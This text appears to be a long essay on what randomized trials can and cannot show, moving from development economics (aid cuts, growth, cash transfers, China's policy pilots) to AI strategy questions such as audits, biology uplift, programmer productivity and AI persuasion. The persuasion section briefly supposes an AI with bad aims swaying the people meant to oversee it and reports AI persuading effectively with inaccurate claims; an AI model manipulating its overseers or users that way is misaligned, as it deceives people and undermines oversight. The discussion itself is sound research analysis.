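In January 2025 the Trump administration froze US foreign aid, and by July it had closed USAID and moved the remaining programmes to the State Department. Evaluations stopped along with the programmes they covered. The Demographic and Health Surveys, national household surveys that USAID had funded in poor countries since the 1980s, also stopped, although other donors later paid to finish some of them. Clemens and Demombynes had used national surveys of this sort to check the claims of the Millennium Villages without collecting their own data, and such checks are now harder.

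The innovation fund closed too, whatever its return per dollar. Former staff have since revived it as an independent fund with private money.

Some people in Washington responded by calling for more trials, hoping that proof that aid works would persuade sceptical politicians to defend it. Todd Moss, in *More evidence won't save development*, calls this politically tone-deaf. Moss, a former State Department official who now works on energy in poor countries, doubts that even a thousand more studies would have persuaded Republicans in Congress to save USAID. He would rather ask the members of Congress who used to champion aid why they stopped. One reader added that the cuts also hit PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV, whose results were easy to document.

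Moss also worries that trials mislead officials. In a trial in western Kenya, very poor households used little electricity and benefited little in the two or three years after they joined the grid. He has met people who took this to mean that connections aren't worth paying for. He thinks the trial was a poor guide to what electricity does for an economy, because researchers can randomize connections to homes but no business would agree to blackouts for a study.

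Moss is probably right about Congress, though one closure by one government is weak evidence of how politicians in general treat research. The case for trials doesn't depend on persuading Congress. Moss accepts that a health or education minister can use trials to get more from a budget, and a minister who has just lost American money still has to decide which clinics to keep open.

Governments in richer countries make little use of trials either. *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials*, an OECD working paper by Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues (2025), lists the obstacles. Results often arrive after the decision, and officials then cite only those that support what the government has already chosen. Strict privacy rules can keep even government researchers from using government data. Many departments lack staff who can tell a good trial from a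 bad one, and many assume that their programmes already work. Several US states paid for "Scared Straight", which took young offenders to see inside a prison. A review of seven trials found that participants were more likely than non-participants to commit crimes later.

Jacobzone and colleagues also warn that agencies evaluating their own programmes tend to protect them, much as Pritchett did in 2002. Their main remedy is a central unit with its own experts, such as the Australian Centre for Evaluation, where half of the paper's authors work. The centre opened in 2023 and has run randomized trials within the government's online employment service. Participation is voluntary, so a department that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part.

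## What trials leave out about growth, scale and national policy

Some policies cannot be tested by random assignment, even when officials are willing. An exchange rate or a trade law applies to a whole country at once, so there is no untreated group for comparison. Critics of the trial movement say that economists who insist on random assignment end up studying only what they can randomize, which leaves out most of the policies that made some countries rich.

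### The argument from growth

Lant Pritchett has made this case for longer than almost anyone. Pritchett (2019), in *Randomizing Development*, argues that lives improve mainly through national development, by which he means a more productive economy, a more responsive state, more capable organizations and more equal treatment of citizens. Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead (2020), in *Growth and the case against randomista development*, turned his work into advice for donors. They published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good with their money. Their argument has three premises:

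- Most of the fall in poverty came from national economic growth.
- Growth depends on national policies, which economic research and advice can improve.
- Trials do not inform those policies.

They conclude that donors should look into funding research and advocacy on growth, which they expect to do much more good than programmes that have passed a trial.

### How poverty fell

Strong evidence ties a country's poverty rate to its median income. Pritchett calculated that, among countries with the same median income, differences in anti-poverty programmes could explain at most 1.2 percent of the total variation in poverty rates. No country with a median income above $5,000 a year has more than 2.5 percent of its people living on less than $1.90 a day. When researchers asked roughly 4,000 people in three Indian states how they had escaped poverty, three mentioned help from a charity. Hillebrandt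 and Halstead point out that Denmark did not become richer than Uganda by handing out more bed nets and deworming pills.

But part of the pattern is arithmetic. If a country's median income equals the poverty line, its poverty rate is 50 percent by definition. A programme that raised the incomes of most people in a very poor country would also raise the median, so the 1.2 percent would not include its effect. And if few governments have paid out large cash transfers, transfers will explain little of the difference in poverty between countries, however well they work.

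Even so, the gains from national growth are much larger than those from the household livestock programme. In trials, the programme returned about $1.60 for every dollar spent. Hillebrandt and Halstead therefore estimate that spending $1 billion on it in Ethiopia, a country of about 100 million people, would be worth $16 per person, whereas national growth has often added thousands of dollars per person.

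Growth explains health less well. People live longer now than people in countries with the same income used to, and Hillebrandt and Halstead credit public health measures with about eight extra years of life expectancy since 1950. Banerjee and Duflo (2020) take a similar position in *How poverty ends*, advising countries to raise living standards with the resources they already have instead of trying "in vain to boost growth".

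### What economists know about raising growth

Pritchett's best-known example is an Indian think tank, the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations, which received money from the Ford Foundation. He believes it helped to prepare the reforms behind two accelerations in India's growth, which he values at $3.6 trillion of extra output. He supposes that Ford gave it $36 million and multiplies the chance that the grant created an effective think tank by the chance that the think tank brought about the reforms:

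optimistic: 0.5 × 0.1 × $3.6 trillion = $180 billion, or $5,000 per dollar

pessimistic: 0.1 × 0.01 × $3.6 trillion = $3.6 billion, or $100 per dollar

To match the livestock programme, the grant would have to produce 1.6 × $36 million, or about $58 million. Raising the chance of the reforms by only 1 in 62,500 would be enough.

Because the potential gain is so large, the conclusion depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. Even Pritchett's pessimistic case assumes that the grant helped. He picked the think tank after India had grown, so a fair estimate would include the cost of similar grants in countries that stagnated, just as the estimate for USAID's innovation fund included the cost of its failures.

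Economic advice can do as much harm as good. In the data that Hillebrandt and Halstead use, the 20 largest growth accelerations were worth $30 trillion and the 20 largest slowdowns cost $35 trillion. A grant that is as likely to contribute to a slowdown as to a boom is worth nothing on average, or less. They rightly reply that critics cannot claim both that advice has no effect and that it is dangerous, but a critic can consistently claim that advice has large effects in a direction nobody can foresee. In their own model, the growth grant also did about as well as the best trial-tested programmes when the assumptions were less favourable.

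Banerjee and Duflo's main objection is that nobody knows how to produce growth. They wrote that its true ingredients "remain mysterious", a line that Sachs (2020) quotes against them in *Trials and Tribulations*. *GDP is a means, not an end*, an article in The Hindu, gives the example of South Korea, which kept growing when Mexico did not, for reasons that economists still understand poorly. Banerjee and Duflo's 2019 book *Good Economics for Hard Times* applies the same doubt to India. Its government had been loosening trade rules gradually since the 1980s, so nobody can know whether growth would have continued without the dramatic reforms of 1991. The counterfactual is missing here too, which undermines the $3.6 trillion figure as well as the probabilities.

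Jeffrey Sachs answers that there is no great mystery about what it takes to end extreme poverty, but his own Millennium Villages did not detectably reduce poverty, which weakens his claim. Pritchett more convincingly points to China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia, whose governments said they were changing policy to speed up growth, partly on the evidence of economists. They made the changes, and growth rose sharply. Anyone who thinks economists contributed nothing has to attribute the result in all four countries to luck.

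But a list of successes leaves out the governments that followed advice and did not grow. Pritchett himself mentions Latin America's lost decades and the slumps in some former Soviet countries. In 2005 he, Ricardo Hausmann and Dani Rodrik published a study of more than 80 growth accelerations since the 1950s. Most of the accelerations did not follow a major change in economic policy, and most major reforms did not lead to an acceleration.

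Pritchett concedes that growth accelerations are hard to predict but cites evidence that collapses are easier. Economists warned Venezuela's leaders that their policies would lead to a crisis, and they did. Easterly's revised results on adjustment also concern extreme policies, such as very high inflation. Economists therefore seem to know more about avoiding disasters than about starting booms, which supports a narrower version of the growth argument. The IMF costs about $1.2 billion a year, or $60 billion over 50 years. To match the livestock programme's return of 1.6 times its cost, the IMF would have to produce $96 billion in benefits, roughly the value of a one in ten chance of averting a $1 trillion crisis. (Hillebrandt and Halstead say 7 percent, apparently because they did not multiply by 1.6.) Whether the IMF has achieved this is again a matter of judgement, but economists can at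 least sometimes predict crises.

### National policies that trials have reached

Trials do sometimes inform national policy. The Mexican government's trial of Progresa influenced the spread of conditional cash transfers, which, according to Ravallion, more than 50 countries now use. Dina Pomeranz and co-authors have run trials on tax policy. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the government to randomize which subdistricts first got a more secure system for paying public benefits. Ogden reports that the experiment covered 19 million people and saved an estimated $38.5 million a year.

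These trials tested how a government delivers benefits or collects taxes. Ogden accepts that trials are unlikely to help with exchange rates, public debt or the consequences of inequality. But he doubts that development economists who study those subjects have more influence. When he wrote in 2019, governments seemed close to abandoning liberal trade, which tens of thousands of economists had defended for decades. He thinks the typical economist can do more good by improving how a programme runs, since there are far more decisions about carrying out policies than about choosing them.

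His claim about influence is as untested as Pritchett's probabilities, and a small chance of changing trade policy might still be worth more than a large chance of improving one programme. Officials' testimony doesn't help much either. Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to India's government, struggled to name a single trial that had helped him with the dozens of policy questions he faced. But his job was mostly about budgets, growth and exchange rates, and a state education secretary might have remembered several.

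### The economists' change of subject

Persuasion's *growth is all you need* complains that graduate students learned to pitch trials to get grants, tenure and attention. By contrast, it says, a sophisticated 2021 paper on the causes of growth had been cited only 22 times.

Trials are still a small part of the field. Ogden cites a count of 454 development papers published in 14 journals in 2015, of which 44, about 10 percent, reported trials. But in the five leading economics journals, the share that year was nearly a third. Ambitious young economists follow those journals most closely, so trials may well have changed what they chose to study.

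It is less clear that trials started the shift away from growth. In a blog post, *Economic growth, to a non-development economist friend*, Pritchett says that donors had already moved from national development to programmes with specific targets by 2000, when there were only a handful of trials. Donors then wanted proof that their programmes worked, and trials could supply it. In *The Randomista Rampage in Development Economics* (2020), the Kenyan economist David Ndii goes further, arguing that the discipline that once studied growth, trade and industry had already died, and that trials were its "last rites". He adds that billionaires' foundations, a growing source of aid, have even less room than governments to meddle in another country's politics, so a method that avoids politics appeals to them. If Pritchett and Ndii are right about the timing, trials did not cause economists to turn away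 from national policy, though they may have discouraged a return to it.

### Ravallion and Rodrik on the choice of questions

Ravallion objects that researchers who rank trials above every other method drop questions they cannot study by randomizing. Trials suit goods that go to particular people, such as pills or loans, better than shared ones, such as roads or courts. They also suit short programmes better than long ones.

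The World Bank's evaluations changed quickly. Before 2005, 19 percent of its impact evaluations used random assignment, compared with 57 percent of those begun in 2005–06 and over 80 percent of those begun in 2007–10. A database of more than 2,200 published evaluations from many organizations shows large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Share using random assignment, % |
|---|---|
| Health | 93 |
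| Water and sanitation | 72 |
| Information and communications technology | 67 |
| Education | 58 |
| Agriculture, energy, transport, economic policy | under 33 each |

These shares alone do not establish a distortion, because a low share in transport might only mean that people who evaluate roads use other methods, as Ravallion would want. To show a distortion, one has to compare the number of evaluations with what governments and lenders spend money on. The World Bank's own evaluators made a similar comparison and found that its evaluations matched its priorities poorly.

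Ravallion's clearest example is deforestation. Families who cut down their trees add to global warming without paying for the damage, and economists have long recommended taxing such damage. But only governments can impose a tax, and few would let researchers randomize one. In Uganda, researchers instead tested payments that a local charity could make to forest owners who left their trees standing. The trial was useful, but a tax would probably have different effects because it makes forest owners poorer, while payments make them richer. Someone who read only the trials might never consider a tax.

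He suggests first choosing the programmes to evaluate, perhaps at random, and then finding the best method for each. This would give a fairer picture of a whole development budget, though some evaluations would be weak because no good comparison exists. Angus Deaton objects to any fixed ranking of methods. In *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, published by The India Forum, he writes that there are only good and bad studies, and that J-PAL was mistaken to run only trials.

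In a 2008 essay subtitled "We Shall Experiment, but How Shall We Learn?", Rodrik asked how to combine trials with other evidence. He thought that how much a study should change someone's mind depends on both how reliably it identifies a cause and how well its result carries over to other places. A trial usually does better on the first and a comparison of many countries on the second, so neither is always the better evidence.

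Rodrik also wanted economists to treat national policy as experimental, in a looser sense than a randomized trial. With Hausmann and Andrés Velasco, he had developed growth diagnostics, a method for finding the obstacle that most limits a particular country's growth. A government would try a remedy for that obstacle, watch the results and adjust. But without a comparison group, it could easily credit the remedy for a boom that would have happened anyway.

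### Varying the share of people treated

An ordinary trial can also test a small programme well and still mislead, because the programme may work differently when it reaches everyone. Ravallion and colleagues randomized which Indian villages saw a film about people's rights under a public employment law, and villagers who had skipped the film learned from those who had watched it. A programme may also affect people outside it through prices, wages and spending, which economists call general equilibrium effects. These can make a programme more valuable than a trial suggests, or nearly worthless.

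Researchers can measure such effects by drawing lots twice, once for the share of people to treat in each area and again for which people to treat. Suppose that a programme reaches one-third of households in some areas and two-thirds in others, and that average incomes afterwards are as follows:

| | One-third treated | Two-thirds treated |
|---|---|---|
| Treated households | 112 | 114 |
| Untreated households | 102 | 104 |

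Within every area, treated households are 10 ahead, and an ordinary trial would report an effect of 10. But untreated households are 2 better off where the programme reached an extra third of their neighbours. If that relationship is a straight line, they would have had 100 with no programme at all. The average gain per household where two-thirds were treated is therefore

(2/3 × 14) + (1/3 × 4) = 10.7,

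while the ordinary trial would imply 2/3 × 10, or 6.7. The straight line is an assumption, and researchers need more than two shares to check it.

Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer, Edward Miguel, Paul Niehaus and Michael Walker (2022) used such a design in 653 villages in western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, identified by their thatched roofs. A lottery determined which villages received money and whether one-third or two-thirds of the villages in each group did. At its peak, the money equaled more than 15 percent of the local economy's yearly output.

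In a trial of cash transfers in Kenya, households that received nothing also increased their spending by about 13 percent, roughly the same gain as recipients had. A trial that compared recipients with their neighbours would have found almost no effect on spending. Recipients spent much of the money locally, which raised local businesses' revenue and their workers' earnings. Prices rose by well under 1 percent, probably because shops and mills had been idle for part of the day and could serve more customers at little extra cost. Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar added about $2.50 to the local economy.

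That estimate is imprecise, and the money came from abroad. A government that paid for the transfers with taxes would reduce spending elsewhere in the economy. Prices might also rise more if every district received cash at once and could no longer buy goods cheaply from its neighbours. But the study answers a question that critics had said trials could not answer. It also reassured people worried by earlier reports that GiveDirectly's transfers had harmed non-recipients.

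In Andhra Pradesh, Muralidharan and colleagues found that poor households gained mostly through higher earnings from private work, and only a little from the public employment scheme that the reform had improved. In France, Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) varied the share of young job seekers who got help finding work across 235 local labour markets. Here, by contrast, those who received help found stable jobs faster partly at the expense of those who did not. The gains soon faded, and the programme had very little net benefit. An ordinary trial would have counted each job taken from someone in the comparison group twice, as a gain for the people helped and as a loss for the comparison group.

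### Contract teachers in Kenya

A programme can also change when a different organisation runs it. In an early trial in western Kenya, a charity gave randomly chosen schools money to hire an extra teacher on a short-term contract. Pupils taught by the contract teachers scored significantly higher in tests than those taught by regular civil servants. Contract teachers are also much cheaper, which made the result attractive to a finance ministry.

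The Kenyan government then decided to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. Tessa Bold, Justin Sandefur and colleagues (2018) built a trial into the reform, with 192 schools across all eight provinces. In some schools the charity World Vision hired and paid the new teacher, in others the government did, and the rest got no extra teacher. The contracts were identical. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations under the charity and not at all under the government.

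The government's teachers were not noticeably different from the charity's, so differences in ability explain little of the gap. Salaries arrived late, and the teachers' union fought the reform. Many government contract teachers came to expect permanent jobs, which gave them much less reason to work harder than civil servants.

A small trial would have missed the union's campaign, because a union has little reason to fight a charity over a few dozen teachers. But it was another trial that exposed the problem. A comparison with past test scores could not have separated the effect of the contracts from the effect of the government. The result comes from one reform in one country during a political fight, so it does not establish that governments always do worse, although other evaluations have had similar results.

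Even a programme that works in a trial may do so for a reason that no longer holds when it is expanded. Argentina's Proempleo experiment gave randomly chosen workfare participants a voucher that entitled any firm hiring them to a wage subsidy. More of them found jobs, but Ravallion reports that hardly any firms claimed the subsidy. Interviews suggested that workers had used the voucher as a letter of introduction. A government that read only the trial's main result might have spent heavily on subsidies that employers did not want, and the voucher would presumably have stopped helping workers once every job seeker had one.

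### China's policy experiments

Rodrik's favourite example of experimentation was China, whose leaders often try a reform in a few provinces, cities or counties before extending it to the whole country. No large government has come closer to scoring national policies by testing them, and China's experiments cover subjects that most trial economists cannot test, such as taxes and market reforms.

Shaoda Wang and David Yang (2021) collected records of more than 600 policy experiments in China since 1980. In more than 80 percent, the test sites were richer than the places left out. Local officials who hoped for promotion also put extra resources into making their experiments succeed, and other places could not match those resources when the policy went national.

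Both habits make a policy look better than it is. Suppose that a reform raises incomes by 5 percent in the richer half of the country and 1 percent in the poorer half. If 80 percent of the test sites are in the richer half, the average result in the experiments is

(0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 1) = 4.2 percent,

but the effect on the whole country, with half its people in each part, is 3 percent. Extra spending at the test sites would widen the gap. Officials in Beijing could correct for this if they knew about it, but Wang and Yang found that they did not fully do so, and national policies suffered as a result.

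Testing a reform in strong sites is a poor way to predict what it will do everywhere, though it can be sensible when the aim is to learn whether the reform can work at all or to win over its opponents with an early success. China's central government, unlike the IMF and most researchers, has the power to choose test counties at random and limit their budgets to what the rest of the country will get. But the officials who run the experiments have little reason to ask for this, since a randomly chosen county might fail.

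## Which AI strategy questions a randomized trial can answer

China's central government could choose its test counties at random because it has many counties and controls them all. Nobody is in that position with advanced AI. A randomized trial can measure what an AI system lets people do, or how auditors respond to a change in their pay, but it cannot test whether the world should build AI more slowly. Much of the argument about AI strategy concerns questions that large.

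### What a trial needs

A trial can answer a policy question if five conditions hold:

- There are many comparable units, such as clinics, villages or people.
- Someone can give the policy to some units and withhold it from others.
- Little of the effect spills over to the units without it.
- The outcome arrives while the answer is still useful.
- People who disagree about the policy agree on which outcome would be better.

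The Kenyan bed net trial came close to meeting all five. The researchers could set prices at its 20 clinics, and it produced results within months. Both sides of the argument wanted more pregnant women to sleep under nets.

Three much-debated proposals in AI strategy are far less suited to randomized trials. The first is to slow frontier development by getting the companies that build the most capable models to train them more slowly or pause. The second is to restrict exports of the advanced chips needed for that training, as the United States has done with China. The third concerns the publication of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can run or alter a model once its weights are published.

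| | Slowing development | Restricting chip exports | Releasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many comparable units? | No, a handful of companies | No, few countries could compete at the frontier | Some, but models differ a lot |
| Can someone assign it? | Only governments, or the companies together | Yes, governments that control the supply | Yes, each developer |
| Little spillover? | No, rivals gain what slowed companies lose | No, buyers can resell chips or rent them out | No, anyone can download the model |
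| Outcome in time? | Not for the outcomes that matter most | Only over years | For everyday uses, but not for rare disasters |
| Agreement on what is better? | No, delay also postpones benefits | No, it depends on which country one wants ahead | Partly |

Suppose six companies were at the frontier and a court drew lots to make three of them slow down. Even if all three slowed companies ended up with better safety records than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. The other three would meanwhile be hiring the slowed companies' engineers and winning their customers, so we could not learn from them what would have happened without the slowdown. And people usually propose that everyone slow down together, which would leave no comparison group.

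Export officials could grant chip licences at random among applicants. They would learn what companies do with the chips, but not whether the controls affect which country leads in AI or what it does with that lead, which is the reason for having them. A developer could also decide at random whether to release each model's weights. But once weights are released, they are available to the whole world, so there is no untreated group for comparison, and the release cannot be undone.

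Each proposal does rest on smaller claims that a trial could test. Researchers could give some safety teams two weeks with a new model and others six, then count the serious flaws each team finds. That would test one argument for a slowdown, that extra time makes AI safer. They could also give some volunteers an open model and others only a search engine, and measure what each group manages to do.

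### Outside audits, link by link

Breaking a claim into parts, as Bates and Glennerster advised for vaccination incentives, shows which parts a trial can test. One claim about AI strategy is that governments should require outside audits of AI developers because audits make a catastrophe less likely. Audits have this effect only if auditors report truthfully, developers fix the problems reported, and the fixes lower the risk.

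*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides evidence on the first two links from a very different industry. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, ordered plants that were likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. By the time of the study, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, while a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. At such low prices, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

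The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, 233 of which were randomly chosen to use a new audit system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central fund. They also sent other experts to repeat the measurements after a random 20 percent of visits, usually within about a week. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

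Under the old system, auditors put 73 percent of their readings for particulates (mostly soot and dust) just below the legal limit. Repeat measurements found only 19 percent there, and most of the true readings were higher. Under the new system, auditors put 39 percent just below the limit and repeat measurements found 14 percent, so the auditors were still too generous, but much less so. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants and found that those under the new system were emitting less.

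More frequent inspections did not have the same effect. In a second experiment, the regulator roughly doubled its own inspections at a random half of the plants, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but in the preliminary analysis pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. Duflo and colleagues think this was because several steps must follow an inspection before a plant is penalized.

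AI developers that pick and pay their own auditors would create the same conflict of interest, and the Gujarat result is a good reason to have someone else do both. It is weaker evidence of how much difference that would make. Anyone with the right equipment can measure soot again a week later and compare it with a legal limit, whereas experts do not agree on how to measure how dangerous a model is. Many plants also reportedly had pollution controls that they had left switched off, so cleaning up was cheap, while a developer might have to delay a product or retrain a model. The trial also changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements had the largest effect.

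To test the first link more closely, researchers could plant known flaws in a set of models, randomly vary who chooses and pays the auditors, and count how many of the flaws appear in the auditors' reports. To test the second link, a regulator could randomly choose which reported flaws to follow up and see which ones developers fix.

The third link is out of reach. If auditors report 80 percent of dangerous flaws and developers fix half of those, audits remove 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, of the flaws. How much that lowers the chance of a catastrophe depends on whether those flaws would have caused one. To find out directly, researchers would have to count catastrophes. Suppose that each company has a 1 percent chance of causing one in any year and that audits halve it. With the usual standards for significance and power, each group in the trial would need about

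(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ 0.005² = 4,700 company-years.

With ten companies, five in each group, the trial would require more than 900 years and about 70 catastrophes. Counting near misses would be quicker, but nobody has data linking AI near misses to later catastrophes. Economists can predict earnings from test scores only because they have measured both in other people.

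### Novices in a biology laboratory

Other parts of the strategy debate depend on what AI lets people do, which is easier to test. One worry is that powerful models released without safeguards could help someone with no training make a dangerous virus. Models already outperform experts on some written biology tests, but those tests don't measure lab skills such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question so far. It is an uplift trial, which gives some people access to an AI system and measures what it lets them do. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps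 for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Experts and superforecasters in a companion survey had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

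This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded. The 95 percent range runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, and Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Results on the smaller steps suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 percent of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without AI, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

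The result is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots could turn most beginners into virologists within weeks. It is less useful for deciding what to release now. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, participants did not have to combine the steps into one project, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photo for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a worst case.

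### Programmers with and without AI

If AI speeds up the work of AI researchers, progress could accelerate and leave governments less time to respond. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, thinks randomized trials with programmers could give early warning of this acceleration.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted a cut of about 39 percent. With AI allowed, the tasks took 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Afterward, the programmers still believed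 that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

The best argument for running such trials is that the programmers wrongly believed AI had sped them up, so surveys alone would have given the wrong answer. But these programmers knew their large, mature projects unusually well, and Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows down other programmers or that later models would have the same effect.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the next February that tasks with AI took 18 percent less time among the ten programmers returning from the first trial, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Among the 47 new programmers, tasks with AI took 4 percent less time, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

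METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. By then, some programmers would not join a study that made them do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they did not submit some jobs because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

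Here selection happens before random assignment, so randomizing does not remove it. Suppose that a programmer's jobs all take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for half of them and saves nothing on the rest. The true saving is 25 percent. If the programmer withholds from the trial three-quarters of the jobs where AI helps, AI helps with only a fifth of the remaining jobs, and even a perfectly run trial would find a saving of 10 percent.

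METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that everyone must do, and assigning each programmer to work only with AI or only without it. Assigning programmers this way would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would drive away even more of those who refuse to work without AI. Any trial that takes a tool away from people has this problem with recruitment, and it gets worse as the tool improves.

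### Arguments with a machine

Persuasion is much better suited to a trial, since volunteers are plentiful and a change of opinion shows up within minutes. Persuasion matters for strategy because whoever controls the most persuasive systems might sway voters, and a system with bad aims might sway the people meant to oversee it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a randomly assigned AI system or human persuader and rated their agreement again. The comparison was a neutral chat about something else.

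| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, points | AI's lead over them, points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics, done paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them did not make them significantly more persuasive. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as briefly and slowly as a person. The AI normally answered with about 300 words in less than a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

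In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. So a single conversation could matter just before a vote or a purchase but would have little effect by the following year. People who talk to such systems every week might be affected differently, but no trial has followed them yet. The volunteers had agreed to spend about 14 minutes in each conversation, which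 few people would do for a political campaign.

### Trials that outlast the model

*AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a Center for Global Development (CGD) note by Tim Ohlenburg, Oliver Hanney and colleagues, examines two registries where economists list planned trials. Nearly one in five of the trials registered in 2026 involve AI, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier.

Most of these trials test products, such as a tutoring program or an advice line for farmers. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) argues that such products need randomized evaluation because usage data cannot show whether people learn more or get healthier. It adds that few studies have been completed.

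The average AI trial in the registries is planned to last 11.3 months. The usual gap between the main companies' flagship releases is less than four months, so the average trial would span more than three generations of AI models. Hong and colleagues finished in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time their models were at least a generation old.

Control groups are the other problem. People in the comparison group can often open a free chatbot on their phones, and then the trial compares the researchers' AI tool with someone else's. Suppose that a good tutor raises test scores by 10 points, whichever company makes it, and that 80 percent of the treated pupils and 50 percent of the others use one. The measured effect is

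10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 3 points.

If use differs only slightly between the treatment and control groups, researchers can correct for this, but the estimate will be very imprecise, as in the Hyderabad microcredit trial. Hong and colleagues avoided the problem by blocking AI on the study's devices and network. Blocking is feasible in an eight-week laboratory study but much harder across a school district for a year.

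CGD recommends publishing results before the paper is finished, keeping a register of failed pilots, and adding a third group that gets a cheaper model that a government could afford to give everyone. Trials can also be quicker. Researchers in Sierra Leone tested an AI tutor on more than 1,700 mathematics pupils in eight weeks and found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. CGD also calls for designs whose results still hold when the model changes, but its note doesn't propose one.

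Repeating the same small trial with each new generation of AI would at least show a trend. METR's two rounds came close to doing this, but their results could not be reliably compared because the programmers had changed how they took part.

### Rules for AI trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues, proposes 33 guidelines as common standards, grouped under five headings. Four headings, taken from an established textbook on experiments, cover whether a study measures what it claims to, whether AI caused the difference, whether the result carries over to other settings, and whether the statistics support it. The fifth covers openness, so that others can check the work.

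Much of the advice, such as registering the study in advance, would be familiar to any economist who runs trials. The advice specific to AI includes logging who actually uses AI in each group, giving both groups the same interface apart from the AI, and fixing the model version for the whole study.

Testing a single model version makes a trial's result easier to interpret, but the result may apply to a model people no longer use. Hong and colleagues instead gave their AI group two new models in August 2025, one of them four days before the trial ended, so their result is about access to the newest models that summer. A government worried about misuse probably cares more about that kind of access, since someone planning harm wouldn't stick to an old model, but changing models during a trial makes it harder to repeat.

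The guidelines also ask for stronger evidence than usual before anyone announces a new effect of AI. They set the threshold for significance at 0.5 percent instead of the usual 5. The persuasion results clear that bar easily. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down does not, because its range reaches almost to zero. The stricter rule has a price, since a trial with the same power needs

(2.81 + 0.84)² ÷ (1.96 + 0.84)² = 1.7

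times as many participants. Recruiting them takes time and money, and more models come out in the meantime. For a fast-moving question, several quick trials with modest samples may be worth more than one that meets the threshold a year too late. Kelly and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better.

### Hanney's case against relying on trials

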